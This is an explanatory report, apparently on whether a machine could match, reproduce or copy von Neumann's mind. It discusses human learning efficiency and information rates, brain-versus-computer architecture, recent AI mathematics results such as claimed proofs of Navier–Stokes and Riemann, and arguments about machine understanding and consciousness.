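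Other researchers train models on video from cameras that children wear on their heads. *EgoBabyVLM* (2026) is a benchmark for how well models learn to connect words with images from video filmed from the wearer's point of view. *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (2026) trains a model of how scenes change on 868 hours of video from 34 children, and another version on 132 hours recorded by a single child between the ages of 9 and 30 months. If that child was awake for 12 hours a day, the camera recorded less than 2 per cent of the child's waking hours in that period.

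Gul and colleagues say it is still hard to get models this small to learn a new task from a few examples in their input. This result matters most for an artificial von Neumann because von Neumann learned in a similar way, at a much higher level, when he read Koopman's paper and saw what to do with it.

### Sutskever's claim about generalisation

Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, said in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He gave the example of asking a model to fix a bug in a program. The model introduces a second bug, and when the user points that out, it brings back the first.

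Ilya Sutskever compares two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for only 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks AI models are like an extreme version of the first. He also says that a 15-year-old knows far less than a model but understands what they know more deeply.

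Sutskever accepts that evolution may explain why people see and move so well, and perhaps why a teenager can learn to drive in ten hours. But mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. Since people learn these well too, he concludes that people must have a better method of learning.

Zheng and Meister suggest, reasonably but not conclusively, that human thought reuses machinery that first evolved for navigation. Champions at memorising digits, for instance, often imagine placing them along a familiar walk. Mathematicians describe Hilbert space in terms of distances and angles, so the same machinery might help even there.

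Sutskever also gave no measurements. He called the gap "super obvious" and declined to describe the principle he thinks is missing. Models have since become much better at mathematics, but only after enormous training, and his criticism is about how much training they need. He did allow that neurons may do more computation than people think, in which case a better learning method might also need much more computing power.

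### Ten bits a second

People may learn from little, but they also put out very little. Zheng and Meister estimate that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits of information a second. Their simplest example is a typist who copies a manuscript at 120 words a minute:

2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

In an interview with The Transmitter, the researchers said that in the next second the typist could produce any of about 1,000 different strings of letters. That is about 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the rate doesn't count actions that leave the text unchanged, such as hitting a key slightly harder or blinking between two letters.

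Tasks that separate perception from movement give similar figures, which suggests that slow fingers aren't the cause. A Rubik's cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, and a champion who solves it blindfolded first studies it for about 5.5 seconds, which makes 65/5.5 ≈ 12 bits a second. The order of a pack of cards contains 226 bits, and a record holder memorised one in 12.74 seconds, or about 18 bits a second. Most of the activities in Zheng and Meister's survey fall between 5 and 50 bits a second. *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* describes how Hick found in 1952 that people's reaction times grew in proportion to the logarithm of the number of choices, as they would if people processed information at a constant rate.

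We can use these figures to check the story about von Neumann and the telephone directory. Suppose a column has 100 entries, and the name, address and number in each together contain about 40 bits he couldn't have guessed, for a total of 4,000 bits. At the card champion's rate, he would have needed nearly four minutes to memorise the column, and at 10 bits a second nearly seven. The story is believable if he studied it for several minutes. If he only glanced at it, he would have memorised it far faster than any memory champion on record could, and Zheng and Meister find the evidence for photographic memory weak.

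Some neuroscientists accept the estimate only for conscious tasks. Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on those tasks "airtight", according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), but thought the rate could be much higher if it included unconscious processes such as walking. A person crossing rough ground constantly adjusts dozens of muscles, and measuring typed text misses these adjustments. Anthony Zador, who was more enthusiastic, told Scientific American that conscious thought seems to have a natural speed limit, though nobody knows why.

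People might also absorb a great deal without noticing. Zheng and Meister reply with an old experiment in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes, which narrowed the range of line directions they saw from 180 degrees to about 40. The kittens' brains adapted, but learning this narrower range takes only log₂(180/40) ≈ 2 bits. The reply works for simple regularities like the direction of lines, but it is less convincing for the thousands of faces, voices and objects that a child learns to recognise.

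### What a proof is worth

If a good typist and a great mathematician both produce about 10 bits a second, we can't use that rate to distinguish them. At 3,000 characters a page and about one bit per character, a 20-page proof contains about 60,000 bits, so the typist can copy it in an hour and 40 minutes. If von Neumann spent 20 eight-hour days finding the proof, he produced about 0.1 bits a second. Letters typed at random carry more information per character than the proof, at log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits each.

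These estimates use Shannon's measure of information, which depends on how hard a message is to predict, not on whether it is true or useful. A wrong proof usually contains about as many bits as a correct one.

In one sense, a proof adds no information to the axioms and the theorem. Given these, a short program could try every string of symbols, in order of length, until it found a valid proof. For a proof of 60,000 bits, this might take around 2⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰ attempts. A mathematician contributes by finding the proof without such a search, and the length of what he writes doesn't measure that contribution. To compare a machine's output with von Neumann's, one would have to count the problems it solves and judge how hard and important they are.

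An accurate copy would presumably have the same low rate, so it would read, listen and talk no faster than he did, relative to its own speed of thought. A direct link to a huge library wouldn't let it absorb the books any faster, because the limit is in the mind rather than the connection. For the same reason, Zheng and Meister think a telephone would serve Elon Musk as well as the brain implants he is funding.

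### Slower and faster copies

Chalmers treats intelligence and speed as separate, so in his view a mind that is only made faster doesn't become more intelligent. This fits this report's definition of equal ability.

Suppose a copy of von Neumann's mind runs 1,000 times slower than the original. The four cases he checked in two seconds during a lecture would take it 33 minutes. It would need about six weeks for what he thought through in an hour, and 27,000 years for the work he did between 1930 and 1957. But it would still reach the same conclusions. It would also forget 1,000 times more slowly, so it wouldn't lose the beginning of a proof before it got to the end.

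A very slow copy of von Neumann would be useless in conversation. Von Neumann learned a lot from colleagues, but the copy would struggle to do so even by letter, because its correspondent might have solved the problem or died before it replied. Birkhoff published his ergodic theorem before von Neumann's appeared, and other mathematicians could more easily publish before a slow copy did.

A copy running 1,000 times faster could do the thinking of those 27 years in ten days. The work would take longer to finish, because some of it depended on other people, experiments and machines. If these took a fifth of his time and went no faster, the copy would finish only 1/(0.2 + 0.8/1,000) ≈ 5 times faster. The gain would be largest in pure mathematics.

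Chalmers describes a possibility he calls a speed explosion. Suppose machines as able as people design computer chips and need two years of their own time to double the speed of computers. Once they run on the faster computers, the next doubling takes one year by an ordinary clock, and the one after that takes six months. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4, the speed would become infinite after four years if physics allowed it, even if the machines never became more intelligent. Stanisław Ulam recalled a conversation with his friend von Neumann about a related idea, that of technology accelerating towards "some essential singularity" in history.

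### A thousand von Neumanns

People can't work on a thousand problems at once. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time. A thousand copies of a mathematician could each work on a different problem, and together they would get much more done than he could, though none of them would be more able than he was.

The benefit of having many copies work on a single problem is less clear. Suppose a copy has a 5 per cent chance of solving a hard problem in a year. If 20 copies try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 per cent. But copies of one man wouldn't be independent, because they would have the same favourite methods and the same gaps, and would tend to get stuck in the same places. Suppose instead that one problem in ten suits his way of thinking, so that each copy has a 50 per cent chance of solving it, and the other nine are beyond him.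 A single copy still solves 5 per cent of the problems, but 20 copies solve only about 10 per cent. If von Neumann solved problems right away or not at all, as one colleague said, extra copies would help even less.

Wigner thought Einstein understood things more deeply than von Neumann did. On a problem that needs such depth, one Einstein might contribute more than the thousandth copy of von Neumann.

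The copies could become more useful by specializing in different subjects. One could study number theory, where von Neumann was weak, and another could study biology. After ten years, their combined expertise would resemble that of a very good university. They would then have to explain their results to one another, presumably at the human rate of about 10 bits a second.

Patel suggests that AI models could avoid this because many instances of one model could learn different jobs and then combine what they had learned, which people can't do. This may be possible for artificial networks that start from the same parameters. But nobody knows how to do it for copied brains, which would require merging ten years of changes in a hundred trillion synapses without damaging what each copy had learned.

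### Whether equal ability includes learning from as little

If a machine needs 90,000 times as many words as von Neumann to reach his standard, whether it is as able as he was depends on what it needs them for. The comparison can leave out the data a mind needs to grow up, because builders have to supply it only once, and a copy of von Neumann as an adult wouldn't need it at all.

Von Neumann was still learning new subjects in his forties, when he took up electronic computers, a field with almost no books. A learner that needs 10,000 textbooks can't learn a field that has only one, however much its owners spend, because they can't buy data that doesn't exist yet. At least some efficiency in learning is therefore part of his ability, since a machine without it couldn't do the same range of work.

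A machine that needed three papers where von Neumann needed one could still have taken up most of the subjects he did. In mathematics, it could also make up for a shortage of reading by setting itself problems and checking its own proofs. This would be harder in economics, where checking an idea often means waiting to see what people do.

The huge ratios for language models describe learning from scratch, so they also don't show how a trained model learns a new subject. A large trained model can often use a paper it has never seen if the text is in its input. It normally loses what it got from the paper once the text is gone, unless it keeps notes or its makers train it further. Olin-Ammentorp points out that brains have no separate training phase, so people can use new information immediately and also keep it.

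How closely a machine must match von Neumann's efficiency at learning depends on the aim. A copy of the man should learn new subjects as fast as he did and make the same mistakes. A new mind of his kind would at first have to be judged mainly on how well it learns, since aptitude for learning is most of what it would share with him. A machine that only has to match his results can use much more material than he needed, wherever that material exists. It has to come close to his efficiency only in new fields, where little has been written and where von Neumann did much of his best work.

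## Whether the internal architecture must be human

A machine could learn as quickly as von Neumann, produce work as good as his, and still be organised quite differently from a brain. In the 1940s and 1950s, von Neumann himself believed that networks of very simple parts could in principle do whatever a brain does, but he expected brains and computers to work in different ways.

### McCulloch and Pitts's networks

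In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts worked out what networks of idealised neurons could do. Von Neumann explained their result in a 1948 lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*. In his version, each neuron has exciting inputs, inhibiting inputs and a threshold of one or two. The neuron sends out a pulse after a fixed delay if the number of exciting inputs active at the same moment reaches the threshold and no inhibiting input is active.

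Such neurons can do logic. A neuron with two excitatory inputs, A and B, and a threshold of two fires only when A *and* B are active. With a threshold of one, it fires when A *or* B is active. If the "or" neuron excites a third neuron and the "and" neuron inhibits it, the third neuron fires when exactly one of A and B is active. Larger networks can follow more complicated rules. As von Neumann put it, a finite network can do anything that someone can put "completely and unambiguously" into words.

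Von Neumann thought this answered people who claimed that no mechanism could perform some particular function of the brain. If they could describe the function exactly, a network that could perform it had to exist. But the network might be too big to fit in a skull, as Block's lookup table would be, and the description might be too long for anyone to write. A rule for recognising triangles with straight sides is easy to state, but it needs more and more clauses to cover triangles with curved sides, gaps or only a shaded interior. Recognising triangles is also a tiny part of seeing that two things look alike. He suspected that the simplest description of that wider ability might be the wiring of the visual brain.

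If mathematical talent is like this, no programmer will ever write it down as a set of rules. AI developers get around this by writing a procedure that adjusts the strengths of a network's connections as it trains on examples. The billions of adjusted numbers then describe the skill the network has learned. They are about as hard to read as a brain's wiring diagram, but training produces them without copying a brain.

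Von Neumann saw a problem with this result in a 1946 letter to Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics. Istrail and Marcus quote him as saying that McCulloch and Pitts, together with Turing, had left the situation "rather worse than before". If some network can produce any given behaviour, researchers can learn nothing about which network is responsible by watching the behaviour, and they have to examine the cells. But he compared the neurological methods of his day to studying a computer with a fire hose.

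In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording used methods from neuroscience to study a simulated computer chip that ran three video games. They found that removing certain transistors stopped only *Donkey Kong* from running, but this revealed very little about how the chip worked.

Von Neumann's complaint is less of an obstacle to matching his mind than to explaining how it worked. If many mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, the builders don't have to find the one his mind used.

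### Slow parts and fast parts

In his unfinished last book, *The Computer & the Brain* (1958), von Neumann compares neurons with the vacuum tubes and transistors of the 1950s. A neuron needs about a hundredth of a second to fire and recover. The artificial components were 10,000 to 100,000 times faster, but neurons used 100 million to a billion times less space and power. In the same space, neurons could therefore do about 10,000 times as many operations a second, provided they worked at the same time. He expected an efficient brain to do many things at once and an efficient computer to do them one after another.

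Not every step-by-step calculation can be done in parallel. A single adder needs 1,023 successive additions to sum 1,024 numbers, while 512 adders working at once need only ten rounds. But a weather forecast that calculates each hour from the hour before has to finish Thursday before it can start Friday, however many adders it has.

Neurons are also imprecise. Nerves signal the strength of a pressure or a light by how often they fire, usually 50 to 200 times a second, and von Neumann estimated that this is accurate to only two or three decimal places. Computers of his day used ten or twelve because errors grow during a long calculation. If each step made the existing error 10 per cent larger, an error of 1 per cent would become as large as the answer after about 48 steps, and an error of one part in 10 billion would do so after about 240.

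Von Neumann concluded that the brain can't rely on long chains of arithmetic. The retina, for instance, reorganises an image using only three synapses in a row. The example that Halmos timed, in which von Neumann checked his four cases in two seconds, fits this idea. His 1948 lecture puts a neuron's recovery time at 1/200 of a second at best, so those two seconds allowed at most about 400 consecutive steps, with a great many neurons working at each one.

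The brain trades precision for reliability. To send a number close to a million by counting, a nerve would need about a million pulses, whereas binary notation needs only 20 digits. But losing one pulse changes the number by only one, while getting the first binary digit wrong changes it by more than 500,000.

Von Neumann inferred that the mathematics the brain uses must differ from the mathematics people write. Turing had shown that one computer can imitate another if it has instructions for interpreting the other's orders. Von Neumann suggested that written mathematics may similarly be a secondary language, built on the one the nervous system uses. If so, a machine could use the same written mathematics as he did without working internally as his brain did.

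Von Neumann's contrast between brains and computers is weaker now, because AI processors do thousands of multiplications at once, often with 8-bit numbers. Eight bits can represent 256 values, or between two and three decimal digits, which is about the precision he estimated for nerves. Hardware affects which architectures are efficient, but it restricts a computer much less than a brain, since a fast computer can imitate a slow, parallel network, while no brain can carry out a billion exact steps in a row.

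### Marr's levels and the comparison with aircraft

The neuroscientist David Marr gave the standard way of separating these questions in his 1982 book *Vision*. His computational level covers what a system works out and why, the algorithmic level covers how it represents information and what steps it follows, and the implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps. When the six-year-old von Neumann divided one eight-digit number by another, the quotient belonged to the computational level. His method, whether long division or a shortcut, belonged to the algorithmic level, and his neurons belonged to the implementation level.

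To equal von Neumann's results, a machine only has to match him at the computational level, meaning in what it computes. To be a new mind of his kind or a copy of him, it must also use similar algorithms.

Marr thought his levels of analysis were only loosely connected, although von Neumann's argument about long calculations shows that the implementation can rule out some algorithms. A bigger problem is that the computational level requires an exact definition of the task, like the one we have for division, and nobody can give one for most of what von Neumann did, such as deciding that Koopman's paper was important.

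People who think the inner workings don't matter often point out that aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. Marr said that trying to understand perception by studying only neurons was like trying to understand flight by studying only feathers. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, quoted by Istrail and Marcus, said that asking whether machines can think is about as relevant as asking whether submarines can swim. He also thought von Neumann's analogies between computers and brains were wild enough for a medieval thinker.

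The comparison with flight has limits. An airliner can carry 300 people across an ocean but can't land on a branch, so a machine can fly and still lack much of what a bird can do. Engineers also have a theory of lift that applies to both birds and aeroplanes and shows which features of a wing matter, but nobody has a similar theory of mathematical talent. And the Wright brothers did copy birds in one respect. They noticed that birds twist their wingtips to keep their balance, and built gliders with wings that twisted too.

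### How a transformer differs from a cortex

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a design that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. A transformer turns each token of text into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention compares each token with the earlier ones and mixes in information from those that seem relevant. Another step then transforms each list separately. The top layer gives a probability for every possible next token, and the program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Information from the top can return to the bottom only as text. Training adjusts all the connection strengths, using a procedure called backpropagation to calculate how much each connection contributed to the model's errors. The strengths then normally stay fixed while the model is in use. The cortex, by contrast,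 is a folded sheet of billions of neurons that exchange spikes without a shared clock. Its regions send many signals backwards as well as forwards, and chemicals such as dopamine change how it responds. Its synapses keep changing as it works, and nobody has shown that it uses backpropagation to change them.

### Solving problems that other people set

If a transformer can do mathematics as well as von Neumann, a machine doesn't need a human architecture to match his results. A year before the latest evidence, the case that a transformer could do this was still poor. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had only found existing solutions that Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing the problems, didn't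 know about.

By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve 42 of the 43 research-level problems in FrontierMath Tier 4, a test by the research group Epoch AI. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that it later solved the only problem no AI had solved. However, the people who wrote these problems already knew the answers. On FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 open problems, the fixed-budget run solved only two.

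OpenAI did much better on open problems with an unreleased model, which is presumably also some kind of transformer. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), it published a proof about the equations of fluid flow. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow could break down, and the answer had carried a million-dollar prize since 2000. The proof describes a vortex that tightens and spins faster without limit. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported the problem as solved, though with some controversy.

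The model found this proof differently from how von Neumann found his. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that about 10,000 agents worked on it together, for a total of 100 years of agent time. They produced roughly 130 billion tokens. At two tokens a word, a person speaking 200 words a minute would have to talk nonstop for more than 600 years to say that much.

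In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts, which it grouped into 372 families of related results (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) tallied the company's claims. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems. OpenAI said it had fully solved 63 per cent of the 372 it published, or about 234, and special cases of another 27 per cent. It therefore claimed full solutions to about 6 per cent of the problems attempted, although it left out results it considered less significant.

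These results needed far less computing than the fluid proof. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, most came from one fixed procedure and each used the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time. If failed attempts took as long, OpenAI used about 32 hours of thinking time for each family it published.

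Very good mathematicians had failed to solve some of the problems. e15's *Špičkový matematik se v noci rozplakal* reports that Hugo Duminil-Copin, a Fields Medalist, had worked for years on 16 of the problems in the release.

### How far anyone has checked the proofs

About 42 per cent of the main results come with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. That is about 156 families, slightly more than the number of papers von Neumann wrote. The other results are less certain. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error the day after the release and revised 14 others. A company representative said OpenAI had published about half of the results without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math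 problems*.

Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) quotes the mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who expects most of OpenAI's AI-generated math manuscripts to be correct or fixable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Another mathematician, Roland Bauerschmidt, called some of the writing AI slop.

A paper may be wrong even when its proof passes Lean, because Lean checks only the statement in the code, which can differ from the one in the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found such a mismatch in the fluid proof. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, but a different one from the paper's. On 10 October, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements in the larger release matched the original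 problems.

On 26 October OpenAI then announced a proof, for any number of dimensions, of the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little space a needle needs to turn around in. It also said it had disproved a widely held assumption about how fast computers can solve certain problems. For a third result, in mathematical physics, Hindustan Times reports that the company kept its 1,147-page proof private while five physicists examined it. That proof is weak evidence for now, because almost nobody can read it.

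The largest claim came from Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. On 20 November he announced that, with help from Anthropic's model Claude, he had found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture related to how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code, too long for anyone to read. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the organisation that develops Lean ran the code through its checker and had "full confidence" in it. The hypothesis is short, so people can check that the code states it correctly.

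If the proof is correct, a person and a machine have together settled a more famous question than any von Neumann settled alone. He may have come closest in 1933, when he solved the fifth problem on David Hilbert's list for one class of groups. The same list included the Riemann Hypothesis.

Many of these proofs may need repairs, but it is no longer plausible that only something organised like a brain can solve very hard mathematical problems. The models learned from human mathematics and may have picked up some human ways of reasoning from it, but they didn't need a cortex to use them.

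### Choosing problems and founding fields

It is less clear that these systems can choose problems well. The fluid problem was already on a famous list, and International Business Times reports that OpenAI started work on it after hearing rumours that Alpöge and another mathematician, Tristan Buckmaster, had solved something related. Several mathematicians suspect that the model came up with some of the October problems itself, because they seem too specific for anyone at OpenAI to have thought of. Infobae says the company didn't respond to a question about this. But coming up with new questions is fairly easy compared with recognising which ones matter.

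In December 2026, outside researchers noticed that an OpenAI proof about circuits that compute with zeros and ones also settled a harder problem than the one the company had set. Fraza's *Штучний інтелект OpenAI несподівано розв'язав складну математичну задачу* names Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University as one of them. Their discovery suggests that the model, or at least the people running it, missed an important consequence of the proof. By contrast, von Neumann heard Gödel describe one theorem in 1930 and found a second one in it.

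There is also some evidence from outside mathematics that judging what is worth doing may be harder for AI than carrying it out. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the research questions from two unpublished machine learning papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. These are only two cases, and newer models might do better.

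The October release also includes a problem from one of von Neumann's own fields. He and Francis Murray founded the study of what mathematicians now call von Neumann algebras, in papers published from 1936. Some of these algebras come from free groups, whose basic elements combine under no special rules. The free group factor problem is whether starting with two such elements gives the same algebra as starting with three. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists a claimed solution. If the solution is correct, the model has solved a problem that many experts couldn't, but the problem exists because von Neumann and Murray thought these algebras were worth studying.

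No AI system is known to have founded a field as von Neumann founded game theory. This is weak evidence that none could, because new fields take a long time to recognise. Von Neumann proved the minimax theorem in 1928, but his book with Morgenstern didn't appear until 1944. OpenAI's October results were only two months old in December 2026, and the company had mostly used its model to answer questions, so nobody had properly tested whether it could start a field.

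### The case for a human-like memory

If AI systems turn out to be worse at long projects, their memory may be the reason. Park (2026) argues in *Position* that language models have only something like implicit memory, which people use for habits and skills. Implicit memory improves gradually through repetition and error. Explicit memory, which depends on a part of the brain called the hippocampus, can store a fact or an event after one experience. Park thinks planning, reasoning and knowing what one knows all depend on explicit memory. He compares a language model that multiplies 17 by 6 to someone who moves the beads of an abacus correctly without understanding numbers.

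The best-known evidence about the hippocampus comes from Henry Molaison. In 1953 a surgeon removed much of his hippocampus on both sides to treat his epilepsy. Afterwards he couldn't form lasting memories of new facts and events, but his IQ two years later was 112. He could still get better at tracing a star in a mirror, though he didn't remember practising. With the same injury, von Neumann might still have solved the puzzle about the fly, but he couldn't have spent years developing a new subject.

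Ordinary artificial networks have a related weakness. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add one to other numbers and then to add two. As it learned the second task, it quickly forgot how to do the first. In 1995 James McClelland and colleagues suggested that the brain avoids this because the hippocampus stores new experiences quickly and replays them to the cortex, which can then learn from them slowly without losing what it has already learned.

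The hippocampus also seems to keep memories distinct by using very few neurons for each. Suppose each memory uses 50 of 10,000 units, chosen at random. Two memories then share on average 50 × 50/10,000 = 0.25 units, so storing one hardly disturbs the other. If each memory used 5,000 units, any two would share about 2,500. Park lists this sparse coding as one of eight requirements for an artificial explicit memory. Others include storing something after one exposure, recalling the whole from a part, and linking new memories to old ones.

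Park goes too far when he says that solving abstract logical problems by statistical habit alone would be nearly impossible. Language models can prove theorems, so either they have more than habits or habits are enough for the task. He replies that models succeed partly because they train on more text than anyone could read, and that a correct answer can't show whether a model understands, since its makers may have trained it on similar problems. He suggests training a model without any multiplication problems, teaching it addition and the definition of multiplication, and then seeing whether it can multiply. This would be a good test of how a model works, but a proof that comes from habit is just as useful if the aim is only to match von Neumann's results.

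Park's eight requirements don't mention living tissue. He states them as equations that a program could satisfy, so the memory he asks for must work somewhat like the hippocampus but could be made of any material. Existing AI agents make up for part of what they lack by keeping notes, and the agents that worked on the fluid problem exchanged 2.7 million messages about it. But reading notes on ergodic theory every morning isn't the same as having learned it, and Molaison would still have had to start again each day even if he had kept a notebook.

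### Hinton's case against copying the brain

Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop backpropagation, spent decades studying how brains learn. In 2023 he said he had come to suspect that artificial networks might have a better way of learning. A human brain has about 100 trillion connections. He thought large language models had at most about a trillion, yet held far more knowledge than any one person. If backpropagation can store more knowledge in each connection than the brain can, building a machine to learn like a brain would be a mistake.

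He also mentioned that copies of one network can pool what they learn, an advantage Patel later described. They can do this because a connection strength means the same thing in every copy, whereas a connection strength taken from von Neumann's brain would have been useless in Wigner's.

Hinton's comparison is about how much a network knows, not how well it learns from limited data. A language model has relatively few connections and learns from an enormous amount of text, while a person has a great many connections and learns from comparatively little experience. Each may have the better method for its own situation. When von Neumann took up electronic computers, he had hardly anything to read about them, so he had to learn from little. This is some reason to imitate how the brain learns, even if backpropagation is better at learning from large amounts of text.

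### Whether trained networks come to resemble brains

The choice between human and non-human architecture would matter less if any network that became good enough at a task ended up working like a brain. Vision research offers some evidence of this. In 2014 Daniel Yamins, James DiCarlo and colleagues compared artificial networks with neurons in a part of the monkey brain that helps to recognise objects. The better a network was at recognising objects, the better it predicted the neurons' responses. The best network explained about half of the variation that a perfect model could. The researchers had trained it to recognise objects, and used the recordings only to find the mixture of artificial units that best matched each neuron.

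In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues made a similar comparison between 43 language models and brain recordings from people who were reading or listening. The best models predicted nearly all of the explainable variation in some of the recordings.

Later work has made that result look less impressive. Brain scans taken a few seconds apart tend to be similar, whatever the person is reading. If researchers fit a model to some moments and test it on others in between, the model can do well from this similarity alone. In 2024 Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and colleagues showed that a signal with similarity over time but no information about language could beat language models on such tests.

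Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues have objected that a network that predicts a brain's activity doesn't necessarily work in the same way as the brain. In experiments by Robert Geirhos and colleagues, people shown a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin usually called it a cat, but networks trained on photographs often called it an elephant. The networks relied much more on texture than people did, though they recognised ordinary photographs well.

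Trained networks probably resemble brains in some ways, especially in the early stages of vision. But this is little evidence about von Neumann's mind, because nobody has compared a network that proves new theorems with the neurons of a great mathematician.

### How much human architecture each goal needs

A copy of von Neumann himself would need a human architecture, reproduced in great detail, because his memories and habits were part of how his brain was organised. That architecture could exist in software, and the computer running it could have any design that was fast enough. A mostly serial digital computer, for example, could imitate the brain, as one Turing machine can imitate another.

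A new mind of the same kind would have to learn as people do, which probably means learning continually and remembering some things after one experience. A transformer wouldn't be such a mind, even if it proved better theorems than von Neumann. The new mind wouldn't need every feature of a human brain, but nobody knows which features made von Neumann exceptional, so the more its builders changed, the harder it would be to say that they had made a mind like his.

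A machine almost certainly doesn't need a human architecture to match von Neumann's results on problems that other people set. The evidence isn't good enough to tell whether it needs one to match him at choosing problems and founding fields. If AI systems keep falling short at those tasks, a more human kind of memory is one of the first things to try, although better training or more freedom to choose their own work might be enough.

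## Whether an equally able copy would understand and be conscious

Suppose a copy of von Neumann can do everything he could. It reads Koopman's paper, proves the mean ergodic theorem and explains the proof to a student. Whether it understands the theorem and whether it is conscious might still be open questions. Here, a being is conscious if it has experiences, such as seeing red or feeling a headache. Philosophers call the felt qualities of experiences qualia.

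We couldn't find out whether the copy was conscious by asking it. Von Neumann would have said he was conscious, so an accurate copy would say so too, whether or not it was true. Chalmers (2014) writes in *Mind Uploading* that complete knowledge of a system's physical structure might tell us whether it is intelligent, but apparently not what it experiences, and nobody has a "consciousness meter" to settle the question.

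Whether the copy would understand depends partly on what "understand" means. In the ordinary sense, someone understands a theorem if they can explain it, apply it to new cases and find the mistake in a false proof, and an equally able copy could do all of this. But Searle thought that a system could have these abilities even if the symbols it handled meant nothing to it.

### The Chinese room

In 1980, Searle imagined a man who speaks only English sitting in a room with a rule book that tells him, in English, which Chinese characters to write in response to which others. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and his written answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he understands no Chinese. A computer also just applies rules to symbols, so Searle concludes that running a program isn't enough for understanding, however good its answers are. Some critics replied that the man is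 only one part of the system and that the whole room understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rule book and work outdoors, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

Other critics suggested a program that copies the activity of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain, which is what an emulation would do. Searle responded by imagining the man opening and closing valves in a set of water pipes, with one junction for each synapse in the speaker's brain. The water flows in the same pattern as the brain's signals, and Chinese answers come out. Searle thought that neither the man nor the pipes understood Chinese. He argued that the pipes have the pattern of the brain's activity but not its power to cause understanding, much as a simulated storm doesn't make the computer wet.

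He thought an artificial machine could think, even without living tissue, if it reproduced whatever in the brain causes thought. So his argument counts against a von Neumann who is only a program, but it allows for one built from other materials that can also cause thought.

In *Could a Machine Think?*, a well-known 1990 reply, the philosophers Churchland and Churchland agree that Searle's Chinese room doesn't understand Chinese. They object to his premise that manipulating symbols can never be enough for meaning, because it is almost the same as his conclusion. To show how such a premise can mislead, they imagine someone in the 1860s attacking James Clerk Maxwell's theory that light consists of electromagnetic waves. The critic argues that if Maxwell were right, a man waving a magnet up and down in a dark room would light the room, but it stays dark. The man does produce electromagnetic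 waves, but he moves the magnet about 10¹⁵ times too slowly for them to be visible.

The man in Searle's room is also extremely slow. Carlsmith's best guess was that 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough to match a brain. At one operation a second, the man would need about 32 million years to do the operations for one second of von Neumann's thought. Searle says speed is irrelevant, and he may be right, but few people can have reliable intuitions about a process that slow.

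The Churchlands showed that the Chinese room story is poor evidence that a program couldn't understand anything, but they didn't show that a program could. They also doubted that the rule-based programs of their day would ever think, because those programs were organised differently from brains. They had more hope for systems that mimic the brain, and an emulation of von Neumann would mimic his very closely.

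### Integrated information theory

In the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's theory, consciousness depends on how strongly a system's parts affect one another. To measure this, one imagines cutting the system in two where the connection between its parts is weakest, then calculates how much the cut changes what the system's present state implies about its past and future.

Two lamps that each copy the other's state once a second are integrated, because if someone cut the wires between them, we could no longer predict one lamp's next state from the other's current state. If each lamp simply kept its own state, the cut would make no difference.

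Suppose an ordinary computer simulates the first pair. It stores the state of each lamp in a memory cell, and a processor reads one cell and writes the result into the other. The two cells never act on each other directly. Each transistor responds to only a few others, and the wiring is the same when the computer calculates a payroll. The theory's supporters judge the computer by these physical parts and conclude that it divides into small groups with very little integration. The theory also has a rule called exclusion, which allows only the most integrated of several overlapping systems to be conscious, so any experience in the parts would not make the whole computer conscious. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (Kanai and Ma, 2026) cites a 2024 argument by Graham Findlay and colleagues that a computer could simulate another system perfectly and still, according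 to the theory, not share its experience.

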